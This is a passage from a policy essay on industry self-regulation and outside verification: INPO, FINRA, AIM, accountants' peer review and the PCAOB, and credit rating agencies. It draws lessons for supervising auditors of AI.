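The title describes the operators' position well, because another serious accident anywhere could have closed the whole industry. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires every reactor operator to contribute if damage from one accident exceeds the insurance of the plant responsible. The operators own a mutual insurer that requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a bad grade costs money even if nobody outside the industry hears of it.

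INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could inspect any plant and shut it down. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. This is close to the threat in DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's model, except that INPO itself called in the government.

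It also helped that there were few operators and that regulation limited competition between them, so a company lost little by sharing what it knew. INPO's effect is harder to measure than Responsible Care's. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. Government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so some of the improvement credited to INPO may be due to the commission.

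### Stockbrokers and the SEC

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) once owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed its dealers. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994) found in *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that dealers almost never used the odd eighths in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. After newspapers reported the finding, the gap in several of the largest stocks fell by about half almost at once.

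In 1996 the SEC concluded that dealers had followed a shared pricing convention and that the NASD had failed to investigate it properly. It also found that dealers had too much influence over the NASD. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary. Investors had paid for the NASD's leniency through worse prices, much as clients do in the model, although here the dealers worsened prices by colluding. Two academics, rather than the NASD, found the evidence in public price data.

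FINRA took over the NASD's work in 2007. It writes rules for brokers, inspects and fines them, and can expel them, which usually ends their business. The SEC's role has grown a great deal. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) recounts that in the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted exchanges to lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door". Gaps emerged in how the exchanges and dealers regulated themselves, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review their rules and disciplinary decisions, change the rules and enforce the law directly.

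It is still unclear how well discipline by a member-run body works for investors. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. Seven per cent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 per cent did. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year.

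These figures suggest that the system lets many repeat offenders carry on. They do not show that a purely public regulator would do better, and some of the recorded misconduct is customer complaints that firms settled. FINRA also deserves some credit for publishing the records that made the study possible, unlike a body that hides everything, as in Núñez's models.

FINRA's power to expel brokers now faces a constitutional challenge. Congress generally can't give coercive power to a private organisation unless public officials keep the final say. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. The ruling was preliminary and covered only expulsion, but it points to a trade-off that Frazier describes. More government review makes a private body's penalties easier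 to defend in court, but removes the speed that was one reason for having a private body. Anyone designing a similar body for AI would face the same trade-off.

### London's AIM market

AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, combines advising and policing more completely than any of these. Every company on AIM has had to retain a "nominated adviser" since the market opened in 1995. The adviser judges whether the company is fit to join, guides it through the rules and answers to the exchange for this work. The company chooses and pays the adviser. The exchange approves advisers and can discipline them, but it also earns fees from the companies they bring in.

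An adviser does have strong leverage over a client company because it can resign. If it does, the exchange suspends trading in the company's shares, and the company loses its place on the market unless it finds a replacement adviser within a month. But the adviser also gives up the client's fees when it resigns, which means that d in the honesty condition is close to 1.

The exchange has rarely punished advisers in public. In 2007 it fined Nabarro Wells £250,000 for failing to check companies properly before bringing them to market, and in 2009 it fined Astaire Securities £225,000. Having so few public penalties could mean that advisers behave well, that the exchange seldom checks on them, or that it deals with most cases privately. The number of penalties alone cannot show which explanation is right, as one would expect from Núñez's work.

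Outcome studies are more useful, though they disagree. *Post-Listing Performance and Private Sector Regulation* (Gerakos, Lang and Maffett, 2013) found that AIM companies gave investors worse returns and failed more often than comparable companies on conventionally regulated exchanges. *IPO Survival in a Reputational Market* (Espenlaub, Khurshed and Mohamed, 2012) found that survival rates were broadly similar to those of new listings in North America, and that companies with reputable advisers lasted about two years longer than the others. Reputable advisers may police their clients better, or they may simply be able to pick better clients. AIM also exists to admit young and risky companies, so some extra failures are to be expected under any supervisor.

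### Conditions for success

INPO is the clearest success among these cases, but it had nearly every advantage, so its record cannot show which one mattered most. Together, though, the cases and the models suggest six conditions to check in other trades, including accounting under its old system of peer review.

1. **One member's failure costs the others money.** Nuclear operators shared an accident bill, while chemical companies mostly shared a bad name. Laws, contracts and insurance policies show who would pay.
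2. **An outsider can see what the body actually does.** Published rules are not enough. The supervisor needs the inspection files, and should compare the number of inspections with the number promised.
3. **A government agency is able and willing to step in.** The best evidence is that it has already done so, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it ordered a shutdown.
4. **Bad work can come to light without the body's consent.** Public data, protected whistleblowers and separate government inspections all raise the chance of a leak. It is worth asking who uncovered the last few scandals.
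5. **Expulsion ends a member's business, and the body has used it on members that matter.** A count of expulsions should separate large firms from small ones, since a body can look tough by expelling only firms whose fees it will not miss.
6. **The people whom bad work would hurt have some power over the body.** They might hold a majority of board seats or be able to take their business elsewhere. If only the firms under inspection can leave, competition will favour the lenient.

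## What changed when accountants lost control of their own supervision?

American accountants supervised themselves from 1977 to 2002, under a system that met few of these conditions. In the mid-1970s, congressional hearings revealed that American companies had bribed foreign officials and hidden the payments from their auditors. Senator Lee Metcalf then held hearings on whether the government should regulate auditors. To avoid a law, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) offered to regulate them itself.

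Firms that audited listed companies joined a special section of the AICPA, and membership became compulsory for them in 1988. Every three years another accounting firm reviewed their work. A five-member Public Oversight Board oversaw the reviews on the public's behalf. Bowsher, the board's last chairman, reminded the Senate in March 2002 of a warning from John Burton, the SEC's chief accountant when the system was designed. Burton had predicted in 1978 that people would see peer review as "mutual back scratching".

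### The limits of the Public Oversight Board

A peer reviewer interviewed the firm's staff, read a sample of its audit files and judged whether its quality controls were sound. The reviewer then issued a clean opinion, an unmodified opinion that listed some weaknesses, a modified opinion for serious weaknesses, or an adverse opinion for very serious ones. A firm could ask the AICPA to appoint a review team, but most firms picked another audit firm to review them. To discourage collusion, the AICPA did not let two firms review each other.

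The Public Oversight Board chose its own members and staff and formally set its own budget, but its money came from audit firms' dues. In January 2000 the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations of auditor independence rules. The SEC had already asked the board to check whether other firms were obeying those rules. In May, according to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), the AICPA's SEC Practice Section refused to pay for the checks, and they stopped.

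The five largest firms then agreed to a narrower set of reviews, which never took place either. In January 2002 the board was still waiting for documents it had requested in July 2001. It had also spent more than a year negotiating a formal charter, which the AICPA and the firms accepted only with a $5.2 million cap on the board's annual budget. The cap was well above the board's usual spending and the AICPA could raise it, so it probably mattered less than the refusal in May 2000.

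Discipline was even weaker. *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by GAO, the investigative office of Congress, describes a system in which the AICPA could not compel witnesses to testify. The AICPA usually put off disciplinary cases for two or three years until any lawsuits were over, because the people suing the auditor could have obtained its files. It often kept the outcome secret, and its harshest penalty was expulsion from the association. Only state licensing boards could stop an accountant from practising, and some had little money for investigations. The Public Oversight Board had no authority over most of this.

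In 2000, an expert panel suggested that peer reviewers treat the board, not the firm under review, as their main client. The AICPA refused. In January 2002, the SEC's chairman announced a replacement for the whole system after private talks with the AICPA and the largest firms. The board, which had asked to take part but was left out, voted to dissolve itself three days after the announcement.

### Enron and Andersen

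Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, a few weeks after announcing that it would correct its accounts for the previous four years. Arthur Andersen had approved those accounts. Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001) put Andersen's income from Enron at $1 million a week. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

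Enron's fees were only about half of one per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had little reason to risk its reputation for Enron. The Houston partners whose income depended on the account had much more at stake. The audit fee alone was $25 million a year, so a ban on advisory work would have roughly halved what Andersen stood to lose by upsetting Enron, but Enron would still have been one of its most valuable clients.

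Another large firm, Deloitte & Touche, was finishing a peer review of Andersen when Enron announced the corrections. Deloitte extended the review to other audits by the Houston office and to Andersen's guidance on the kinds of transaction that had gone wrong. It did not look at the Enron audits, because peer review normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit. Staff of the Public Oversight Board spent about 700 hours overseeing the review and agreed with Deloitte's decision to give Andersen a clean opinion.

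Andersen announced that the result came from the most extensive peer review in its history. Deloitte had examined 240 audits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*, and its previous review, in 1998, had reported no problems either. Days after the announcement, Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents about Enron.

In fairness to Deloitte, a clean opinion did not mean that every audit was good. Andersen audited roughly 2,300 listed companies, so a random sample of 240 would have missed any particular one about nine times in ten. Excluding audits that were the subject of lawsuits is harder to defend, since those were the most likely to be bad. CNN Money (2002), citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that SEC staff had examined peer reviews of the five largest firms and concluded that the final assessments often did not reflect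 major mistakes the reviewers had found.

The SEC had also missed the problems at Enron. *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a staff report of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, found that the SEC had not reviewed any of the company's financial filings after 1997. The accountants' system had a government agency overseeing it, as the theory of self-regulation recommends, but the agency did little checking.

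The Congressional Research Service (2002) recorded that a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002 and that the firm had stopped all audit work by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty. By then the firm was gone, and large companies had four big auditors to choose from instead of five.

### Was peer review any use?

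The best study of the peer review programme found that it had some value, even though Andersen's case makes it look worthless. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 peer reviews from 1997 to 2003 and counted how many listed clients each audit firm won and lost in the following year. In 914 of them, a single audit firm had reviewed another.

| Opinion | Firms | Average change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
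|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 60 | 29 |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 71 | 70 |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 2 | 12 |

Hilary and Lennox found two signs that clients were learning from the opinions, rather than leaving firms they already knew to be bad. Opinions had no significant link with firms' gains and losses of clients in the year before they came out. Clients also reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, such as poor internal controls, but not to those they could. Firms with clean opinions were less likely to have audited a company that the SEC later accused of misleading accounts, so the opinions were at least partly accurate.

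In these results, companies moved on average towards auditors with good peer reviews, presumably because investors and lenders trust accounts more when a respected firm has checked them. This suggests that companies wanted more than a lenient auditor, since a bad review might have attracted those that only wanted an easy pass. An AI developer whose customers care about safety could have the same motive to choose a respected auditor.

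However, the typical firm in the sample had 25 staff and one listed client, and Hilary and Lennox left Andersen out. Their study is good evidence that peer review was informative about small audit firms, but much weaker evidence that it was informative about the largest ones.

Some evidence also supports the critics. Reviewers who competed with the reviewed firm in the same area gave harsher opinions than reviewers from elsewhere. It is at least as likely that the reviewers from elsewhere were lenient as that the rivals had a reason to find fault. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, later found that audit firms were more likely to change reviewers after a modified or adverse opinion, shopping for reviewers much as their clients shopped for auditors.

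### What Sarbanes-Oxley put in its place

President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002. It restricted the advice that auditors could sell to the companies they audited and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise them. Almost every feature of the PCAOB addresses a complaint about the body it replaced.

| | Self-regulation, 1977–2002 | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
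| Who picks the supervisors | The Public Oversight Board picked its own members | The SEC appoints five members |
| Who pays | Audit firms, through dues they could withhold | Listed companies and brokers, through a compulsory fee |
| Who examines the auditor | Usually another audit firm, chosen by the auditor | The PCAOB's own inspectors |
| How often | Every three years | Every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years for other firms that audit listed companies |
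| Access to evidence | Depended on cooperation | Firms that refuse can lose their registration |
| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion from the AICPA or its section | Loss of the right to audit listed companies |
| What the public sees | An overall opinion and a list of weaknesses | Serious faults in individual audits, with the client's name removed |

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company, and the PCAOB can fine it or revoke its registration. The PCAOB also writes auditing standards. Exactly two of its five members must be or have been certified public accountants, which keeps some expertise on the board without giving the profession a majority.

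The SEC approves the PCAOB's rules, controls its budget and hears appeals against its penalties. Congress originally let the SEC dismiss board members only for good cause, but in 2010 the Supreme Court held that this shielded them too much from the president's control. The SEC can now remove them without cause.

This arrangement had trouble from the start. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2002) reports that the SEC voted on the first members in October 2002 before it had finished checking their backgrounds. The first chairman, William Webster, resigned within weeks, after it emerged that he had led the audit committee of a company under investigation for fraud.

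### Did inspections improve audits?

The early inspection reports seem to have had little effect on which auditors companies chose. Lennox and Pittman studied all 545 reports the PCAOB issued through 2007. Just under half listed no faults. The number of faults made no difference to how many clients a firm had afterwards, even after Lennox and Pittman adjusted for inspectors examining more audits, and so finding more faults, at bigger firms.

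They trace this to what the PCAOB's reports leave out. Peer reviewers gave each firm an overall opinion and described the problems in its quality controls, and those were the parts clients had reacted to. The PCAOB gives no overall opinion, and the law forbids it to publish criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes them within twelve months. That gives firms a strong reason to fix the problems, but a client comparing two auditors never learns which of them had more to fix.

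The PCAOB seems to have found peer reviews informative. Of the peer-reviewed firms it inspected in 2004, 12 per cent had received a modified or adverse peer review opinion, compared with 3 per cent of those inspected in 2005 and none of those inspected in 2006 and 2007. Inspectors apparently visited the worst firms first. Those firms were also the most likely to stop having peer reviews once inspections began.

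Clients may pay more attention to inspection reports now. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and many said the reports were an important part of how they judge an auditor, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. The chairs were speaking to the body that writes the reports, so some of this praise was probably politeness.

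Inspections could still improve audits even if clients never read the reports, because auditors know that inspectors may review their files. This effect is hard to isolate because inspections began for nearly all American auditors within a few years, alongside many other reforms. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) avoided this problem by studying foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect their auditors too, but some governments, including China's, did not let its inspectors in.

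Auditors open to inspection warned more often than other auditors that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and had clients whose profits showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began. Lamoreaux found the effect in countries both with and without their own audit regulator. More warnings do not always mean better audits, since a nervous auditor may warn too often. But all three measures are consistent with better audits, and this is probably the best evidence that inspections change what auditors do.

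*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) looks at investors instead. If investors trust a company's accounts more, its share price should move further when it reports a surprising profit or loss. The new regime reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor, the end of their financial year and the inspectors' schedule, so the paper could compare companies already under it with those still waiting. Share prices reacted significantly more strongly to surprises once the regime applied, and trading around annual reports also rose.

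Most of the other reforms of 2002 don't explain that pattern, because they didn't take effect on the same schedule as the inspections. But the study measures trust, which could rise without audits improving. Together with Lamoreaux's results, it makes a fairly good case that public inspection helped. Neither study shows that inspection prevents the rare disasters that worried Congress in 2002.

### Failures under public oversight

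KPMG had been doing badly in inspections, and from 2015 it hired people from the PCAOB who brought or obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Senior partners then had staff go back over those audits and improve the files. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle. The scheme shows that the firm took inspections seriously, and that inspections depend heavily on surprise. Inspections of AI auditors would too, because an auditor who knew in advance which files a supervisor would open could improve them first.

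The same settlement covered cheating in KPMG's internal training exams. Auditors had shared answers, and some had altered the web link to an exam to lower the pass mark and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right. In 2022 Ernst & Young paid $100 million because its staff had cheated on exams, including the ethics part of the accountants' licensing exam, and because the firm had withheld evidence of this from the SEC. KPMG's Dutch firm paid $25 million in 2024 over cheating by hundreds of staff. These cases are a reason not to rely much on training and ethics requirements in a law on AI auditors, even though such requirements are easy to write.

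BF Borgers, a small firm in Colorado, is a worse embarrassment for the PCAOB. In May 2024 the SEC accused it of "massive fraud" affecting more than 1,500 filings. Its staff had copied files from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. Between 2021 and mid-2023, about 369 clients made filings that relied on its work, and at least three quarters of those filings included work that broke PCAOB standards. Borgers and its owner paid $14 million and accepted a permanent ban from this kind of work. The firm was registered with the PCAOB throughout, but registration and inspection evidently did not stop it from taking on hundreds of clients while doing very little auditing.

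Germany had also moved the supervision of auditors to a public body, APAS. In June 2020 the payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in banks probably did not exist. Ernst & Young had approved its accounts for about a decade. The head of APAS lost his job after it emerged that he had traded Wirecard shares while APAS was looking into those audits. In 2023, almost three years after the collapse, APAS fined Ernst & Young €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

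The conflict of interest in the APAS case had nothing to do with who governed or funded the supervisor. A supervisor outside the profession's control still needs ordinary rules about what its staff may own and where they may work next.

### The PCAOB since 2025

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then used its existing powers to force out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, in July. Crenshaw (2025), then an SEC commissioner and plainly unhappy about the decision, called it a "compelled resignation" in *Statement On The Departure Of PCAOB Chair Erica Y. Williams*. The SEC had also dismissed a chair in 2021, after the previous change of president.

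The SEC (2026) cut the PCAOB's budget for 2026 by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million. A week later it named a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had retired in 2019 after forty years at Ernst & Young, and three new members. Only one member of the old board stayed. The compulsory fee protected the PCAOB from the audit firms, but the SEC could still cut its budget and replace most of its board.

Some critics think the PCAOB needed cutting. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, points out that its budget grew by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025 and argues that a body able to charge more than 8,400 companies has no natural limit on its spending. That is a reasonable worry about any supervisor with a guaranteed income. But the speed with which the SEC cut the budget casts doubt on Cato's claim that the SEC's control of it is ineffective.

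The new board has also begun to change the rules. In the spring it asked for comments on how inspections and inspection reports should work. In June it proposed to drop a requirement, adopted in 2024, that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, as Corso (2026) reported in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

Discipline may be moving to the SEC, which set up its own group for auditor cases in March. One argument for this, from the SEC's chief accountant, is that the law makes the PCAOB keep its cases secret until they are over, so audit firms "slow roll" them and put off the bad publicity for years (National Law Review, *Reading Between the Lines*, 2026). The PCAOB is still doing this work, though, and in November it reorganised its enforcement division into five specialised units (Ceresney, June and Flinn, *What PCAOB Division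 Reorganization Means For Enforcement*, 2026).

The PCAOB also reports the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. For the four largest firms together, that share was 26 per cent in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20 per cent in 2024, and 8 per cent in the 2025 inspections, whose results were published in August 2026. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 28 per cent in 2024 and 5 per cent in 2025.

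CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the latest improvement. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent. With about 64 audits inspected at each firm, luck is a very unlikely explanation. The PCAOB had published a study explaining the improvement a year earlier, but it published none this time. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. This could mean some firms persuaded the board to delete findings from the drafts, which the law allows them to contest in private.

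This evidence is circumstantial, as the post admits. Auditors may have improved, or inspectors may have chosen easier audits. Outsiders can't tell which, just as they can't tell why there were so few penalties on AIM. Companies' later corrections to their accounts should help settle the question, because better audits ought to lead to fewer corrections. Meanwhile, the secrecy around draft findings makes the PCAOB's best news hard to believe.

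### Britain's missing reform

Britain has tried to follow the American example but has not succeeded. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, an official review recommended replacing the Financial Reporting Council, which supervises auditors, with a stronger regulator that would have full statutory powers and a compulsory levy. Successive governments agreed. The government promised a draft bill in July 2024 but abandoned it in January 2026, citing the cost to business.

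The existing regulator can still punish audit firms, and it fined KPMG £21 million in 2023 over its audits of Carillion. But eight years after that scandal, Britain still hasn't passed the law, while Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy. Reformers of AI auditing may likewise have only a short time to act after a disaster.

### What peer review still covers

Peer review has continued, but since 2004 it has dealt mainly with audits of private companies, which the PCAOB does not inspect. The AICPA still runs the programme and publishes an *Annual Report on Oversight* about how it checks the reviews.

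The programme also covers SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how well a company's controls protect its customers' data. Software and AI companies routinely show these reports to business customers. When an accounting firm issues them, its peer reviewer must examine at least one report on a service provider's controls. The PCAOB has no role, because a SOC 2 report is not an audit of a listed company's accounts. The client conflict therefore arises both between the company and its accounting firm and between that firm and its reviewer.

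## What did official approval of rating agencies and device certifiers achieve?

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must buy an audit whether or not investors value it. From 1975, American regulators wrote credit ratings into so many of their rules that borrowers had a strong reason to buy them, though no law required it. This gave rating agencies a captive market much like that of auditors, and for three decades almost nobody supervised the agencies.

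### Official status without a supervisor

Stockbrokers must keep enough capital to absorb losses. In 1975 the SEC let them hold less capital against bonds that at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" had rated investment grade, meaning fairly unlikely to default. SEC staff clarified in a letter the next year that the term referred to Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Brokers now needed less capital for a bond with these ratings than for an equally safe bond without them, so a rating was worth paying for even if investors learned nothing from it.

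*Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on the SEC's archives, shows that SEC staff warned that ratings might be unreliable and argued over whether to endorse agencies paid by the borrowers they rated. Some wanted to rely on market prices instead. The SEC adopted the rule anyway, and its term for approved agencies spread into regulations for insurers and even universities.

Supervision did not spread with it. In 1994 the SEC acknowledged that its rules did not define the term or provide any formal way to monitor the agencies it had recognised. A new agency had to ask for a staff letter, and the staff considered whether the main users of ratings already thought it credible, according to the SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007). That test is hard for a newcomer to pass. Before the 2008 crisis,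 the SEC had recognised ten of about 150 rating agencies.

Scholars disagree about how much official status mattered. The law professor Frank Partnoy calls it a "regulatory license" that let ratings become less informative without the agencies losing business. The economic historian Richard Sylla thinks the designation was a minor detail and that the agencies grew because investors needed them. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* cites research that favours Partnoy's view. That research found that an agency's ratings began to affect companies' borrowing costs soon after the SEC recognised the agency.

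### The borrower pays, and the agency helps

Rating agencies used to sell their opinions to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. These fees paid for expertise. Moody's never had more than four employees between 1920 and 1935, but by 1995 it had 560 analysts and S&P had 800.

It also created the client conflict, which became much worse when banks began selling mortgage-backed bonds. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell claims on the pool in layers, or tranches. Losses hit the bottom tranche first and the top one last, so the top one could earn the highest rating, AAA. Banks then pooled tranches from many such deals into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which they again divided into tranches. A larger AAA tranche let the bank raise money more cheaply.

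A bank can redesign a CDO to get a better rating much faster and more easily than an ordinary company can redesign itself. The working version of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how banks obtained these ratings. The agencies gave banks free access to their rating software, so a bank usually knew the likely result before it asked for a rating. The bank and the agency then discussed the assumptions. If they could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. Since the sale often depended on getting a specified rating, the agency was in effect advising on the design of the CDO it was about to rate.

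Official approval did not prevent disastrous credit ratings. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) attributes 42 per cent of all write-downs by financial institutions worldwide to collateralised debt obligations built from other asset-backed securities.

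The failure rate could have been high even if the agencies were not lenient, because house prices fell further than almost anyone had expected. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) avoids this problem by comparing one leading agency's ratings with what its own model implied at the time. Across 916 CDOs, the agency frequently made the AAA tranche larger than the model implied. In the working version of the paper, 84 per cent of the adjustments favoured the bank, and on average the adjustments moved an extra 12.1 per cent of the deal into the AAA tranche.

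The agency added the most AAA debt to the weakest deals. In the fifth of CDOs for which its model allowed the least AAA debt, the model allowed 42.6 per cent and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth for which the model allowed the most, the agency added essentially nothing. Griffin and Tang found that two possible justifications, experienced managers and insurance on the deal, did not explain the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

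The agency had also relaxed the standard itself. Until April 2007, 91.2 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default-risk standard for AA, the next grade down. Allowing for both problems, the average AAA tranche had the protection of a BBB tranche, near the bottom of investment grade.

S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that there was no evidence of analyst misconduct, and that an SEC examination had found no sign that S&P lowered its standards to please issuers. The SEC had reviewed more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. But research on unconscious bias would predict few incriminating emails even if the ratings were biased, because analysts who talk themselves into a generous assumption sincerely believe it.

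*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) offers more telling evidence by comparing two departments inside one agency, one that rated new deals and one that monitored old ones. The two had different financial incentives, and the rating department used more favourable assumptions. CDOs that it had treated more favourably were more likely to be downgraded later, so the monitoring department seems to have judged the risks better.

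*Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that agencies raised their ratings when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, so banks were not only choosing the most favourable of several honest opinions. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating.

### Were payment and competition to blame?

S&P's switch from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974 offers a rough natural experiment, because Moody's had already switched and rated many of the same bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P still charged investors, and rose to match them after the switch. The rise occurred only in bonds where S&P had more to gain from leniency, either because it could expect higher fees or because the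 issuer was weaker.

Higher ratings can be more accurate if the old ratings were too harsh. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same period and found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default once issuers paid them. Both findings could be true, because issuers' money bought more analysts and better access to companies but also gave the agencies a reason to rate their best-paying customers generously. Any early damage in ordinary corporate bonds was modest. The disaster came later, in new, complicated securities produced by a handful of large banks.

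The evidence on competition is similarly divided. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that Moody's and S&P's ratings rose as Fitch grew from a minor agency into a serious rival. Their ratings also became worse at predicting default and less closely related to the yields investors demanded. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined this and found no link between Fitch's market share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The case that competition raised ratings is therefore weaker for corporate bonds than for CDOs, where there is direct evidence that agencies responded to each other's leniency.

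Rating agencies' advisory work seems to have done harm in India, where disclosure rules made the payments for it visible. Baghai and Becker (2017), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, found that companies that bought other services from an agency got higher ratings from it, yet defaulted more often than others with the same rating. Researchers never got as clear a result for auditors' consulting fees, probably because a default is easier to measure than a bad audit.

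### The reforms

Congress first acted in 2006, after the agencies had rated Enron investment grade until days before it went bankrupt. The new law required the SEC to publish its criteria and let it inspect and punish registered agencies, but barred it from regulating how they reached their ratings. Newcomers had to produce testimonials from institutional investors who had used their ratings for three years. The U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations* exempted agencies that already had a letter from SEC staff.

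After the crash, the SEC banned agencies from rating securities whose structure they had recommended. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an Office of Credit Ratings to examine every registered agency once a year, and required federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. In Europe, a single supervisor, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), has registered and inspected agencies since 2011. It can fine them or withdraw their registration, but it may not interfere with the content of a rating. In 2019 it fined Fitch about €5.1 million for failings over conflicts of interest involving a shareholder.

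It is hard to say that ratings improved. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) reported that after Dodd-Frank, agencies gave lower corporate ratings but also issued more false warnings of default, and that investors reacted less to their downgrades. The agencies seem to have been protecting themselves. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016, is more encouraging. It finds that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win market share. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, Partnoy (2017) argues that the reforms failed altogether and that the big agencies remain very profitable while telling investors little.

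Under supervision, rating agencies can no longer openly help to design what they rate, so Partnoy's verdict is too sweeping if it means that supervision changed nothing. But the reforms still let issuers choose and pay their rating agency, which was the main problem.

### The plan to assign rating agencies

Congress came close to taking the choice of rating agency away from issuers. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board, made up mostly of investors, to assign an agency to each new structured security. The issuer would still have paid, and could have bought more ratings from agencies of its choice, but investors would always have seen one rating from an agency the issuer had not picked.

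House and Senate negotiators weakened this into section 939F of Dodd-Frank. The SEC had to study the idea for two years, and then had to set up an assignment system only if it judged one necessary or appropriate. Its staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013 but did not lead to a rule.

There were reasonable objections to assigning rating work. An agency that gets work by assignment has less reason to improve its methods unless the board rewards accuracy, and the board may have to wait years for enough defaults to judge accuracy. Scholl raises the same objection about AI, where random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make private verifiers innovate. Investors might also mistake an assigned rating for a government guarantee. The proposal was politically difficult as well, because Dodd-Frank was meant to reduce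 regulators' reliance on ratings, while section 939F would have involved them more deeply in producing ratings.

These objections don't show that assignment would have been worse than letting issuers choose, and nobody knows whether it would have been, because the SEC never ran a trial. The wording of the law made inaction easy by letting the SEC drop the plan without determining that a better one existed.

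### Private ratings since 2018

American life insurers must hold more capital against riskier bonds. Dodd-Frank told federal agencies to stop relying on ratings, but this did not apply to insurance rules because the states regulate insurers. State regulators set common standards through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which since 2004 has in most cases automatically converted rating agencies' ratings into NAIC risk grades. More than 152,000 securities got their grades this way in 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026).

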